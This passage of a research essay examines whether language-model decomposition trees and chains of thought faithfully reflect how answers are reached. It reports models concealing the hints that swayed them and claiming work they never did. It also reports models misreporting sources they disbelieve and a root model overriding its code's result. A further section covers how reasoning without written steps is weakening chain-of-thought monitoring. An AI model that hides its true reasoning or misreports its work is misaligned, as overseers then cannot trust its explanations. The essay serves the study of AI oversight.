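Δᵢ = P(y | q, a₁, …, aᵢ, …, aₙ) − P(y | q, a₁, …, aᵢ′, …, aₙ)

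The runs with the original subanswer show how much the parent's answers vary by chance. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses unchanged reruns like these as the basis of its method for finding the cause of agents' failures, and reports a confidence interval with every effect. *ReplayRCA* (2026) replays the agent's original action as a placebo, in the same way as it replays the replacement.

The replacements should include some that ought to change the answer and some that ought not to. Here are invented results for two versions of the root in the lease example, with 100 runs for each text from call 3:

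| Text the root receives from call 3 | Answer a reader would expect | Yes answers from root A | Yes answers from root B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, 119 days. (original) | Yes | 98 | 98 |
| The tenant gave 119 days' written notice, which is enough. | Yes | 97 | 98 |
| Yes, 95 days. | Yes | 96 | 97 |
| No, 47 days. | No | 4 | 97 |

Root A uses what call 3 reports. Its rate of yes answers falls by 94 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about ±5 points) when the notice is too short. The second row shows that it doesn't rely on the word "Yes", and the third shows that it responds differently to harmless and important changes. If root A had switched to no at 95 days, it would have been sensitive to the text without using it correctly.

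Root B relies on what leases usually allow. Its rate of yes answers falls by one point, and a hundred runs of each version are enough to rule out a fall of much more than five points. Ten runs of each would not be enough, because even if all twenty answers were yes, the true rates could differ by more than 25 points.

The auditor also has to decide how much of the tree to rerun. The test above keeps every other message fixed, so it measures only the effect on recomposition, but an early subanswer can also change later subquestions. Suppose call 1 returns "Clause 14" and leaves out rider 3. The root still receives "Ninety days" from call 2 if the auditor keeps the later messages. If the auditor reruns everything after call 1, the root's question to call 2 covers only clause 14, and the answer is sixty days.

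*CausalFlow* (2026) looks for repairs to failed agent runs by replacing one step and rerunning all the later ones. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of ten search results and lets the agent continue from that point, so any difference comes from the missing document.

Shah points out that rerunning everything after a step also redraws the random choices in later steps. If a later step caused the failure, even an irrelevant early step will seem to matter, because rerunning from there gives the later step another chance to succeed. Shah therefore looks for the last step whose effect is clearly different from zero. An auditor can avoid the problem by testing one parent and holding its other messages fixed.

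However, fixed messages can contradict the replacement. The root's subquestion to call 3 mentions ninety days' notice. If the auditor changes call 2's subanswer to "150 days", the root has two notice periods in its context. It may use the ninety days and still answer yes, even though it read call 2's subanswer. To avoid this, the auditor has to change every copy of the fact.

Testing one replacement for each subanswer in the lease tree, with 100 runs of each version, takes 1,300 runs: 400 for the four parents with their original subanswers and 900 for the nine replacements. The same test on the tree of 88,573 calls described earlier would take nearly 12 million runs, so an auditor would have to choose which parents to test.

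### When two subanswers carry the same fact

Replacing subanswers one at a time can miss dependence when two of them give the same information. Suppose call 3b had included the date of the letter in its reply: "Yes, a letter of 2 December 2026; it names 31 March 2027." Call 3 would then receive the date of notice from both 3a and 3b.

The auditor replaces 3a's subanswer with "Not found". Call 3 takes the date of the letter from 3b and returns 119 days, as before. The auditor then restores 3a and deletes the date from 3b, and call 3 again returns 119 days. Each test suggests that the date had no influence, but if the auditor removes both copies, call 3 has no date to count from.

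The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit between the two copies of the date. Both copies start out missing and are restored one at a time. A copy's Shapley value is how much restoring it raises the chance that call 3 returns 119 days, averaged over every possible order. If the chance is 0.98 with at least one copy and 0.02 with neither, the first copy restored raises it by 0.96 and the second adds nothing. Each copy comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.48.

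Shah also tested the method on the opposite problem, a simulated failure that happened only when two steps both went wrong. Testing one step at a time assigned the two steps more total blame than there was to divide. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and almost zero for a third step that played no part. Their total was very close to the true value of 0.91. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes Shah's use of Shapley values as a way to detect both redundancy and synergy among steps.

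A parent with n subanswers has 2ⁿ combinations of present and missing subanswers to test, so a parent with eight has 256. Shah samples some of the possible orders instead of running them all. A first step that takes less compute is to search the subanswers for repeated facts and remove all the copies together.

### Designs that force dependence

A developer can give the root only its subanswers to work from, instead of testing whether it uses them. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) divides each step of reasoning between two model calls. The selection call receives the question and a list of facts, and picks the relevant ones. The inference call receives only those facts, without the question, and writes what follows from them. For example, when the question is what Emily is afraid of, the selection call picks "Emily is a wolf" and "wolves are afraid of mice". From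 these, the inference call concludes that Emily is afraid of mice.

The researchers argue that the model therefore "cannot ignore reasoning when producing the final answer". Selection calls often made up facts when they could write freely, so the researchers had the model score each fact on the list and used the highest-scoring one. With this design, a model with 7 billion parameters did almost three times as well across ten logic tasks as it did when answering directly, and it often beat a model forty times its size. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), a follow-up, also restricts selection to the listed facts.

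In the lease example, the last call would receive two statements: the lease requires ninety days' written notice, and the tenant gave 119 days' written notice. It could conclude that the notice was long enough without being told that the tenant hopes to leave or what the brother thinks. But the call that selected those statements would have had both pieces of information, and it could leave out a rider that weakens the conclusion. The last call could also draw on what it learned in training. Hiding the question makes that training less likely to favor a particular answer, but doesn't prevent it.

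A program can replace the last call altogether. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call their version of this "faithful-by-construction". A model translates the question into a chain of subproblems written partly in ordinary language and partly in code. An ordinary solver then runs the code to get the answer. Depending on the task, the code may be in Python, in the logic language Datalog, or in a language for planning problems, as the project's page from DebugML explains. For the lease, the code might be:

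```
required = 60 + 30
given = (date(2027, 3, 31) - date(2026, 12, 2)).days
answer = given >= required
```

The solver computes 119, compares it with 90 and returns true. A reader can work out without repeated runs that if clause 14 required 100 days, the total would be 130 and the answer would be false.

The guarantee covers only the steps after the translation. A model still had to read 2/12 as 2 December before it could write the first date into the code, and the code doesn't show why it chose that reading. *Logic-LM* (2023), which uses a similar design for logic problems, describes its reasoning as faithful as long as the model formulates the problem correctly. This condition mixes faithfulness with correctness, because a program based on a wrong translation answers the wrong question but still shows how the system got its answer.

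*Moxia* (2026) extends the idea to the explanation users read. In one example, the language model extracts two numbers from a mathematical question, and ordinary code does the rest and records each step. A separate component turns the recorded steps into prose. It has no access to the question and uses no language model, so it can't add a step that didn't happen. Of 4,780 correct answers in a test, 4,770 came with such a derivation.

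These designs work only if the software returns the program's result and no model can change it. In the published run of a recursive language model, the root model wrote its own answer instead of returning the one its code had built. These designs also need a final step that someone can write as a program. Comparing two notice periods qualifies, but choosing between two designs for a city's transit system probably doesn't.

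### Audits of agents

Researchers have recently begun to run intervention tests on language-model agents, but few of these tests involve trees of subquestions. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) tested a single chain of reasoning from an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Khanzadeh reversed the logic of the first step and let the agent continue. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then scored how similar the new answer was to the original. Khanzadeh counted a nearly unchanged answer as a violation of faithfulness.

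The violation rate was 92 per cent for general knowledge, 96 per cent for science and 20 per cent for mathematics. In one case, the audit forced the agent to begin by denying that humans cause global warming, but its final answer was almost identical to the original. Khanzadeh concludes that such reasoning is mostly a performance and that the answers come from what the model already knows.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. Khanzadeh also reports that agents often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to their original view. An agent that writes down a correction and then follows it has used its reasoning, even though its answer stays the same. The size of the study is also unclear. The paper describes 500 queries but reports an overall rate for 30 audits, and two separate groups drawn from a total of 30 can't have rates of 92 and 96 per cent. The difference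 between mathematics and the other subjects is more informative, because it suggests that agents depend less on written steps when they already know the answer.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) comes closer to testing messages between calls. In teams of four agents, the last agent could check a requirement and then act, act at once, or do nothing. Zhu kept the other three agents' work fixed and varied only whether the last agent received their message. Across four models, the last agent broke the rules in 21.4 per cent of cases with the real message, 5.0 per cent with an uninformative message in the same format, and 1.0 per cent with no message. Most of the effect therefore came from the message's content. In further analysis, the effect depended strongly on whether the message recommended checking first or acting at once.

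In a second set of tasks, the last agent needed information that was only in the message. Receiving the real message raised the rate of safe, successful completion by 74.2 points compared with no message. Zhu designed both sets of tasks to produce such situations, so the figures don't measure how often they occur in real systems.

Parents sometimes override the answers they receive. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows a run in which the call that wrote the final answer chose C, although two agents working independently had chosen B, which was correct.

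Parents may also accept a result they doubt. Yang and colleagues gave agents false results from an arithmetic program. Two of the models with visible reasoning had noted a conflict in 88 to 96 per cent of the cases where they adopted the false number, and had usually written the correct number as well. Yet across the arithmetic and web-search tests, only 4.2 per cent of the answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user. In a tree, the next parent up would receive the number without the doubt, and a reviewer would find the doubt only by opening the call.

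Simple instructions helped a little. When Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results by making more calls, the share of false sub-agent claims the models adopted fell from 39.0 to 35.2 per cent. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge reduced the share to 29.3 per cent, but it also reduced their accuracy when the summaries were correct, from 68.1 to 63.7 per cent.

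No one appears to have repeated the 2023 comparison of chain of thought and the two kinds of decomposition on current models. The newer audits show that current models can depend heavily on the messages they receive, but not whether separate contexts still make a model's reasoning more faithful than a single chain of thought does.

Running the same 1,200 questions again would not settle this, because a current model probably knows many of the answers and could give them without the subanswers. Bentham and colleagues found this problem in a related score, under which reasoning is unfaithful if the model gives the same answer without it. After they corrected for models' preferences for certain answer letters, more accurate models scored as less faithful, and accuracy accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the score.

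A better test would use questions that the root can't answer from memory. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted false claims about papers more often when the papers were published after the agents' training data ended. The test could use newly written leases with unusual notice periods, since the root would have to get the periods from its subcalls to answer correctly.

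## Whether the reasoning written inside a call is the reasoning used

Even if every parent in the lease tree uses the subanswers it receives, call 2a can still mislead an auditor by quoting clause 14 as support for a figure it would have returned anyway. The auditor can't detect this by replacing subanswers, because call 2a is a leaf, meaning it is at the bottom of the tree and receives no subanswers, so the auditor has to test the reasoning inside the call.

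Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of test on single calls outside any decomposition tree. In a cue test, researchers add a hint to the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In an editing test, they edit the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes.

### Cue tests

Turpin and colleagues introduced cue tests in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They wrote prompts that favored one answer, for instance by saying that a supposed expert had suggested it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the models' answers shifted towards the suggested one, but their chains of thought never mentioned the suggestion.

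Researchers usually run each question with and without the cue. If the answer switches to the one the cue suggests, they assume the cue caused the switch, and they count the reasoning as faithful only if it mentions the cue. Suppose the root in the lease example answers no, but answers yes once the tenant adds that their brother, a solicitor, is sure the tenant can leave. If the root's reasoning covers only clauses and dates, it counts as unfaithful.

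*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where the hint influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness.

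Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the share of these whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. When Young classified the same cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint. They appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed. A transcript that stores subanswers without the reasoning behind them would therefore lose most of these acknowledgements.

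The place where a cue arrives matters too. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt also contained evidence of someone's preferences. The same text arrived either in the user's message or in a tool return, which is text that a program sends back after the model calls it. The researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, and calculated

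unrecorded share = F × (1 − R)

F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and R is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. If F is 50 per cent and R is 60 per cent, the unrecorded share, F × (1 − R), is 20 per cent. On every model, the unrecorded share was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher for tool returns.

This may be the closest of these results to recomposition, because a parent receives subanswers much as it receives tool returns. Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source was not a reliable remedy, since it narrowed the difference on seven models but widened it on four. On four of those seven, the unrecorded share for user messages went up.

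### Editing tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed the truncation and planted-mistake tests that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used on decomposition. They ran them on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Here are the truncation results for four of the sets:

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Truncation score (0 to 1; higher means the answer needs more of the reasoning) |
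|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The reasoning changed the model's answer on more than 60 per cent of the algebra problems but on fewer than 10 per cent of the easy science questions. The model could already answer nearly all of the science questions without written steps, so the steps had little effect. Reasoning can also change answers without improving them, as it did on the logic questions.

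Lanham and colleagues found that larger models often relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On sums, where the researchers could control the difficulty, reasoning also made less difference when the model was larger or the sum was easier. This fits the later finding by Bentham and colleagues that accuracy explains much of the variation in such scores.

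Two other edits tested whether the reasoning helped the model in ways the text didn't reveal. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computation alone wasn't helping the model. Rewording it hardly changed accuracy, so the exact phrasing probably carried no hidden information. The result with dots may not hold for newer models, since *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning models use the tokens they write for computation unrelated to their meaning.

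If the answer stays the same when the written reasoning is cut, that doesn't prove the reasoning is false. A model might identify the notice period as soon as it processes clause 14, and then write an accurate account of where the figure came from. Cutting that account wouldn't change the answer. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful.

### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue

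Both kinds of test interfere with the prompt or the reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which the second question reversed the order of the comparison in the first, so one correct answer was yes and the other no.

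When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that the comparison was not meaningful for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no. Each question was run 200 times, and the model answered no in 99 per cent of runs of the first and 63 per cent of runs of the second.

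The researchers ran every question ten times on each of 15 models. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a low limit on reasoning length. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates of 3.2 to 19.6 per cent, before the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

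The unfaithful pairs can't all result from different wording leading a model to recall different facts, because in a median of 18 per cent of them the model kept its facts and changed only its argument. The low rates also don't show that the remaining reasoning is faithful. The test detects only contradictions, and a model can answer both questions correctly while giving reasons it did not use.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found cases where a model answered a hard mathematics problem correctly without the work needed to support the answer. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then gave the right answer, claiming that a careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, although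 its reasoning contained nothing resembling one.

They conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an automated way to find more cases without hints, including some where the reasoning omits important parts of the decision.

### Faithful reasoning and informative reasoning

Reasoning that omits or misdescribes a step isn't fully faithful, but it is still informative if a reader can use it to detect the behaviour they care about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, bases its argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) on this distinction. It compares the chain of thought (CoT) to a scratchpad that a model uses for complicated work.

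In one of METR's invented examples, a clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, adds 7, and answers 23. The claim about the dream is false, so the reasoning is unfaithful on a strict definition. But the reasoning shows the whole calculation, and a reader can tell that the model did not solve the original problem.

METR first examined a weakness in the earlier cue tests, which used multiple-choice questions. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 such questions without any cue. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. Some of the reasoning that earlier tests scored as unfaithful for not mentioning a cue may therefore have come from runs where the cue didn't affect the answer.

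For its own experiment, METR chose mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It added 131 different clues, some of which stated the answer while others required doing a calculation or solving a puzzle. METR also measured how often each model could work out the clue when it had to answer immediately, to find the clues that a model could use only by writing out its reasoning.

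METR examined 21,272 runs with those complex clues and found three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it worked the clue out. In a separate test, OpenAI's o3 model received the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and judged whether there had been one. It identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2 per cent of those that did not. Even when the clues were simple enough to use without writing, it identified about 99 per cent of the runs that used them.

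The detection figures may be too favorable. Models usually ignored the clues, so METR wrote an unnatural prompt to make them use the clues, which left oddities in the reasoning that probably made detection easier. METR also tried to make models conceal their use of complex clues, with little success, but it used only prompting, which cannot show what a model could do after training.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought has to compress a computation spread across a whole network, so an omission may make it incomplete without making it false. In their tests on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the reasoning failed the cue test because it didn't mention the hint. But replacing the failed reasoning with dots often changed the answer, in up to 60 per cent of cases for one model, which shows that the reasoning had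 contributed to those answers.

They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in marks beside an answer. A transcript normally contains one attempt, so the 90 per cent figure can overstate how often an auditor would see the hint mentioned. A model that mentions a hint in only 10 per cent of its attempts has about an 81 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16.

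*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why written reasoning might reveal what a model is doing. On sufficiently hard tasks, a standard transformer has to write out its reasoning and use the text as working memory, because it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before producing the next token. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning by habit, but it doesn't have to include everything that matters.

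Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring chains of thought alongside other safety methods, but they call the opportunity fragile because further training or a new design could make the reasoning less readable or less necessary. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), recent models are increasingly able to work without written reasoning, which already casts doubt on the future of this kind of monitoring.

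A sceptic can accept METR's results and still consider the omission of simple cues disqualifying. If a cue can decide the answer in a single step and leave no trace in the chain of thought, someone who reads that chain to approve the answer can't conclude that nothing improper shaped it. METR concedes that reasoning may not reveal simple behaviour, such as a model taking a protected characteristic into account when it reviews a résumé. Korbak and colleagues likewise warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when the model did not need to write its reasoning down.

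Many consequential decisions are simple in this sense. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 16 of 42 medical AI papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model. A doctor reading such an explanation might want to know whether a patient's sex or a colleague's note influenced the diagnosis, and neither influence requires calculation.

*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a blog post by nostalgebraist, responds that other methods of explaining models have similar problems and give less expressive explanations. That may be a good reason to keep using chains of thought, but it doesn't follow that a chain of thought with no visible problems is evidence that the decision had none. The sceptics are right that written reasoning can't certify an answer, but METR's evidence supports using it to detect complicated misconduct.

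### The reasoning of a single leaf

Written reasoning is least dependable when a model can answer without it, and leaves tend to be such cases because decomposition splits a hard question into easy ones. A current model can probably find a notice period on one page without writing any steps. The argument from working memory fits the whole tree better than it fits a leaf, because intermediate results that one model would write in a long chain of thought, such as the ninety-day total, appear in a tree as messages between calls.

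Lanham and colleagues' results for easy sums and easy science questions are therefore likely to carry over to short subcalls. Acknowledgement rates from cue tests are a poor guide to leaves because those tests use exam questions with a hint placed in the prompt. A leaf with a neutral subquestion may receive no hint, but the page it receives can contain one, such as a handwritten note from the landlord that ninety days is normal, and the leaf may follow the note without mentioning it. None of these studies ran calls inside a tree, so their rates don't describe subcalls that answer questions written by another model.

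For a leaf, an auditor usually wants to know only whether the answer came from the passage it received. A correct citation does not show this. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a model that uses a document to produce its answer from one that already knows the answer and then finds a document that agrees. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents to answer from. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

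A leaf may also misreport a passage that conflicts with what the model believes. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents that were identical except for their central claim, which models accept in one document and reject in the other. They asked 22 model versions to summarize each document. Every version reported the claims it rejected less faithfully than the claims it accepted, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and faithfully reported only 66.7 per cent of the claims it rejected.

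Sometimes the summary stated the opposite of the document without warning. One version of the open-weight model Tulu 3 did this for 46.9 per cent of the rejected claims on safety-related subjects. Reading the reasoning helped with some models but not others. Claude often argued in its reasoning that the document was misinformation, which a reviewer could see. When GPT-4o failed, its reasoning typically discussed structure or style and never mentioned whether the claim was true.

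These documents resemble the input to a leaf, so the result probably transfers, but more to some subjects than to others. When not asked to reason step by step, every model faithfully reported at least 86.6 per cent of claims on subjects where it had no confident belief. A model may expect a lease to require sixty days' notice, but it has little reason to think a clause requiring forty-five is false. The risk of misreporting would be greater in a tree that reviews medical studies, where a model is more likely to have confident beliefs.

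The intervention test for parents also works on a leaf if the auditor alters the passage instead of a subanswer. Suppose the auditor changes "sixty" to "forty-five" on page 61 and reruns call 2a several times. If nearly every run returns forty-five, the call takes the figure from the page. If most runs still return sixty, the quotation in the call's reasoning did not determine the answer. The auditor can also delete the clause and check whether the call reports it missing.

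*MemoReason* (2026) is a benchmark built on similar changes, with factual, fictitious and partly altered passages. Its instructions tell the model to answer "Cannot be determined" when the document does not settle the question. The altered figures should be plausible, because Zahraei and colleagues found that Claude sometimes treated surprising documents as parody or thought experiments. A notice period of nine years, for example, might test whether the model becomes suspicious of the document rather than whether it uses what the document says.

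This test shows whether the answer depends on the page, but the reasons the leaf gives need a separate test. Call 3a wrote that it read 2/12 as 2 December because other dates in the lease put the day first and the landlord's reply mentions December. If both pieces of evidence are in its context, the auditor can rewrite the other dates with the month first and remove the mention of December, leaving 2/12 unchanged. If the call still returns 2 December in almost every run, it probably reads dates with the day first by default, and the reasons it gave had little to do with its answer.

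## How much a call can work out without writing it down

A leaf call's answer can be independent of its written reasoning when the task is small enough for the model to do without writing any reasoning down. The size of task that models can do this way rose sharply in 2026, and one leading model may now be able to answer whole questions that a developer would have split into a tree.

### Why long reasoning has passed through text

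Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer combines activations from the layer below with activations from earlier in the text and passes the result up. After the top layer, the model picks a token. Information only moves upwards during this process, so a model with 100 layers can do about 100 steps that each depend on the previous one, however long its prompt is.

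Writing gets round this limit because the chosen token goes back in at the bottom of the stack. A model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer can chain up to about

L × (T + 1)

dependent steps. With 100 layers and 500 tokens of reasoning, that is about 50,000 steps instead of 100. But any chain longer than L has to pass through the written tokens, and each token carries little information (under 18 bits if the model chooses from 200,000 possible tokens). Long reasoning therefore tends to leave its intermediate results in the text, which *Monitorability Is Trainable* calls a "monitoring surface".

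Xu et al. (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found evidence that on tasks combining several steps, the final answer formed in the model's activations only near the end of the written reasoning. Earlier activations held a coarse hint of the answer, and this hint was less accurate than the model's answer when it had to reply immediately.

The limit applies to steps that depend on earlier steps. A single pass can still do a lot of work in parallel, such as comparing one clause with every date in the context within the same few layers.

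Ought's fifteen-minute limit restricts how much reasoning a person can do in one workspace, but models have no equivalent limit. A developer can cap the number of tokens a call writes, but the cap doesn't reduce how much the model computes in each forward pass, and a tight cap may lead the model to do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

A tree of calls shows a line of reasoning only if no single call can do all of it without writing it down. Suppose a question would take a person an hour. If the model can do only five minutes of such work without writing, it has to put most of the intermediate results in messages or chains of thought. But if it can do the full hour, the log may contain ten calls and all their messages without showing how the system reached its answer.

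### Measurements from 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how much new models can work out without writing it down. In AISI's 2 December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

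Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among tested models was about 6 minutes. Both figures come from a Chinese news report on AISI's results, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). According to the same report, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

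The minutes in a model's time horizon describe the difficulty of the problems, not the time the model takes. Researchers usually get this figure with a method that METR introduced for tasks in general. They estimate how long each problem takes a person, then fit a curve to the model's success rate. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied this method to easy mathematics problems that models had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every nine months. At that pace the best models would have reached about nine minutes by the end of 2026. The human times were themselves a model's estimates: ryan_greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 how long each problem would take a typical participant in the AIME, an American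 competition for strong school students.

AISI's first estimate for Astra, in September 2026, was about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for the model, which warns that this figure may be too high because the training data may have included test problems. AISI also had little time for the test.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a separate test on 37 sets of problems. Astra was instructed to begin its reply with the final answer, and it used no hidden reasoning. The main difficulty was that many sets were too easy. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten, so the data hardly showed where its success rate would fall. A curve fitted to the 31 sets with short answers gave a time horizon of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper bound.

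To steady the curve, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of problems lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate dropped to about 19 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead left out the sets on which Astra's performance did not vary, the estimate was 9 minutes. They judged 15 to 40 minutes most likely, which agrees with AISI's figures but depends heavily on the assumed zero scores.

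The results also varied widely between kinds of task:

| Task | Correct answers without written reasoning | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 24 minutes | 17 to 41 minutes |
| Shell commands from a description | 85% | 13 minutes | 6 minutes to 4 hours |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes | 1.3 to 1.7 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes | 50 seconds to 2.1 minutes |
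| Crosswords | 24% | 28 seconds | 23 to 34 seconds |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 15% | 15 seconds | 7 to 25 seconds |

Minutes of human work are therefore a poor measure of how many dependent steps a model can chain. A model may solve a twenty-minute problem by recognising its type, while a grid puzzle that takes a person one minute can need more dependent steps than the model's layers allow. None of these tasks involves finding and combining clauses in a long document, so the horizon for work on a lease is unknown.

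One set does resemble a task that Christiano and colleagues decomposed, which was to trace an item through repeated applications of a rule. The set requires chains of lookups, and Astra answered correctly for up to ten lookups without writing anything down. A tree for that task would still record every intermediate item, but a model like Astra might not need those records to answer.

A horizon at 50 per cent reliability can mislead in both directions. The curve that gives 19 minutes has the form

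p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.55)

where t is the length of the task in human minutes and p is the chance of success. It gives Astra an 80 per cent chance only on tasks of about a minute and a half, so a developer who needs reliable answers would still want written reasoning for almost everything longer. But the curve falls slowly. It gives 59 per cent at ten minutes, 40 per cent at forty, and about 20 per cent at four hours, though the last figure depends heavily on the imaginary sets. In a tree with thousands of leaves, an auditor can't dismiss something that succeeds one time in five.

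These tests measure what a model can do when it has to answer immediately, but not how often it does large pieces of work without writing them down, even when it is free to.

### Why the limit is rising

Part of the increase comes from ordinary progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Developers measure the resulting base model by its perplexity. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, this is

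exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower perplexity in the base model improves reasoning without written steps. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The researchers call the ability to reason without written steps an imperfect proxy for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models improve.

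*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence that supports the same conclusion. A base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without writing down its reasoning. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so this ability will grow even if no developer wants it to. draganover asks every leading laboratory to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

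A model's design can also raise the limit directly. A looped transformer runs text through the same layers several times before producing each token, so L layers used r times allow about L × r dependent steps. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer.

In latent reasoning, the model carries its intermediate steps forward as activations and never turns them into tokens. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that researchers can still examine these activations with probes, which are small classifiers trained on them, or with decoders that turn them into text. It isn't clear how much of the unwritten reasoning these methods recover.

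Older research on filler tokens was more reassuring. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from meaningless text before their answers, which fits what Lanham and colleagues found with rows of dots. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that this had changed by Opus 4.5, whose score on easy competition mathematics rose from 45 to 51 per cent when a row of counting numbers came before the answer. Astra gained about 12 percentage points from 500 filler tokens in the September test. Filler lets a standard transformer do more work in parallel, but it does not allow longer chains of dependent steps.

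### A leaf that settles the root question

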